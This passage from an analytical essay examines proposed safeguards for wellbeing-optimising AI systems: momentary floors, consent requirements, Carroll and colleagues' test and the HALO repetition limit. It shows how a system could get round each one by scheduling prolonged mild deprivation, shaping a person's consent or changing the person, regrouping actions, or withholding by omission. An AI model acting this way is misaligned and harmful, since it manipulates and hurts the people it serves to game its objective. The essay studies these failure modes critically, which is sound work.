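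A floor on how bad any single moment may be rules out a rare extreme low, but not a long mild one. Suppose gains count double and the system must never let the person feel worse than −1. It can't drop the level from 10 to 6, but it can keep the level 1 unit below the baseline, which then falls by half a unit per period. After 18 periods the baseline has fallen from 10 to 1, and the person has felt −1 in each period, for a total of −18. Restoring the level to 10 then brings gains of 9, 4.5, 2.25 and so on, which add up to 18, or 36 when doubled. The net total is +18, so the system would still schedule the deprivation, spread over 18 dreary periods.

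A strict floor could also block pain that serves a purpose. An operation may leave a patient below any reasonable floor for a few days, and a system that could not allow this might refuse the operation. Designers could make an exception for pain that prevents worse pain, but the system would then need a reliable way to tell treatment from deprivation.

### Consent and limits on repetition

A consent requirement would let people choose a fast or a cold swim and stop the system from imposing one. It would also work against schedules that depend on secrecy, such as withholding something and hiding that it was available. But a single agreement at the start may not be enough. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek longs to be a poet, although the life would make him unhappy. A system that followed his original wish would encourage him to become one and then keep him writing, at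 a score of −10 per step. A right to quit at any time would also protect the later Derek.

Consent is also weaker when the system can influence it. A system that expects to gain from a low has a reason to make it sound attractive, or to change the person into someone who will agree. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which every version of the person that the system could bring about must judge the system's policy to be at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because his original self never wants to see the conspiracy theories. A schedule of lows could fail because one version of the person objected to it, but a demanding course of study could fail for the same reason, even if most graduates were glad to have taken it.

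Henry and colleagues propose a different approach, HALO, which would limit how often an AI system repeats an action. Before acting, the system looks up similar behaviors in a database or asks people to suggest values for a new one. It then calculates how much repetition gives the most benefit and how much starts to do harm, and chooses the action with the best result. In their main example, making paperclips, an office worker might want five and have no use for more.

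HALO treats a behavior as always undesirable if even its first use brings no benefit. This rule would block the plan based on Solomon's theory, in which the first painful exposure leaves the person 6 units worse off and only later ones bring a gain. It would also block an uncomfortable first gym session, unless the values in the database included the health benefits.

The result also depends on what the system treats as a single behavior. If gains count double and the system treats taking something away and giving it back as one behavior, the first use is worth +4. HALO would then allow the cycle and limit only how often the system repeated it. If the system treats the two steps separately, HALO would forbid taking the thing away, but giving it back would look more valuable the longer the person had gone without it. The system might not need to take anything away, because it could stop providing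 dinner, and a limit on repeated actions does not cover a failure to act.
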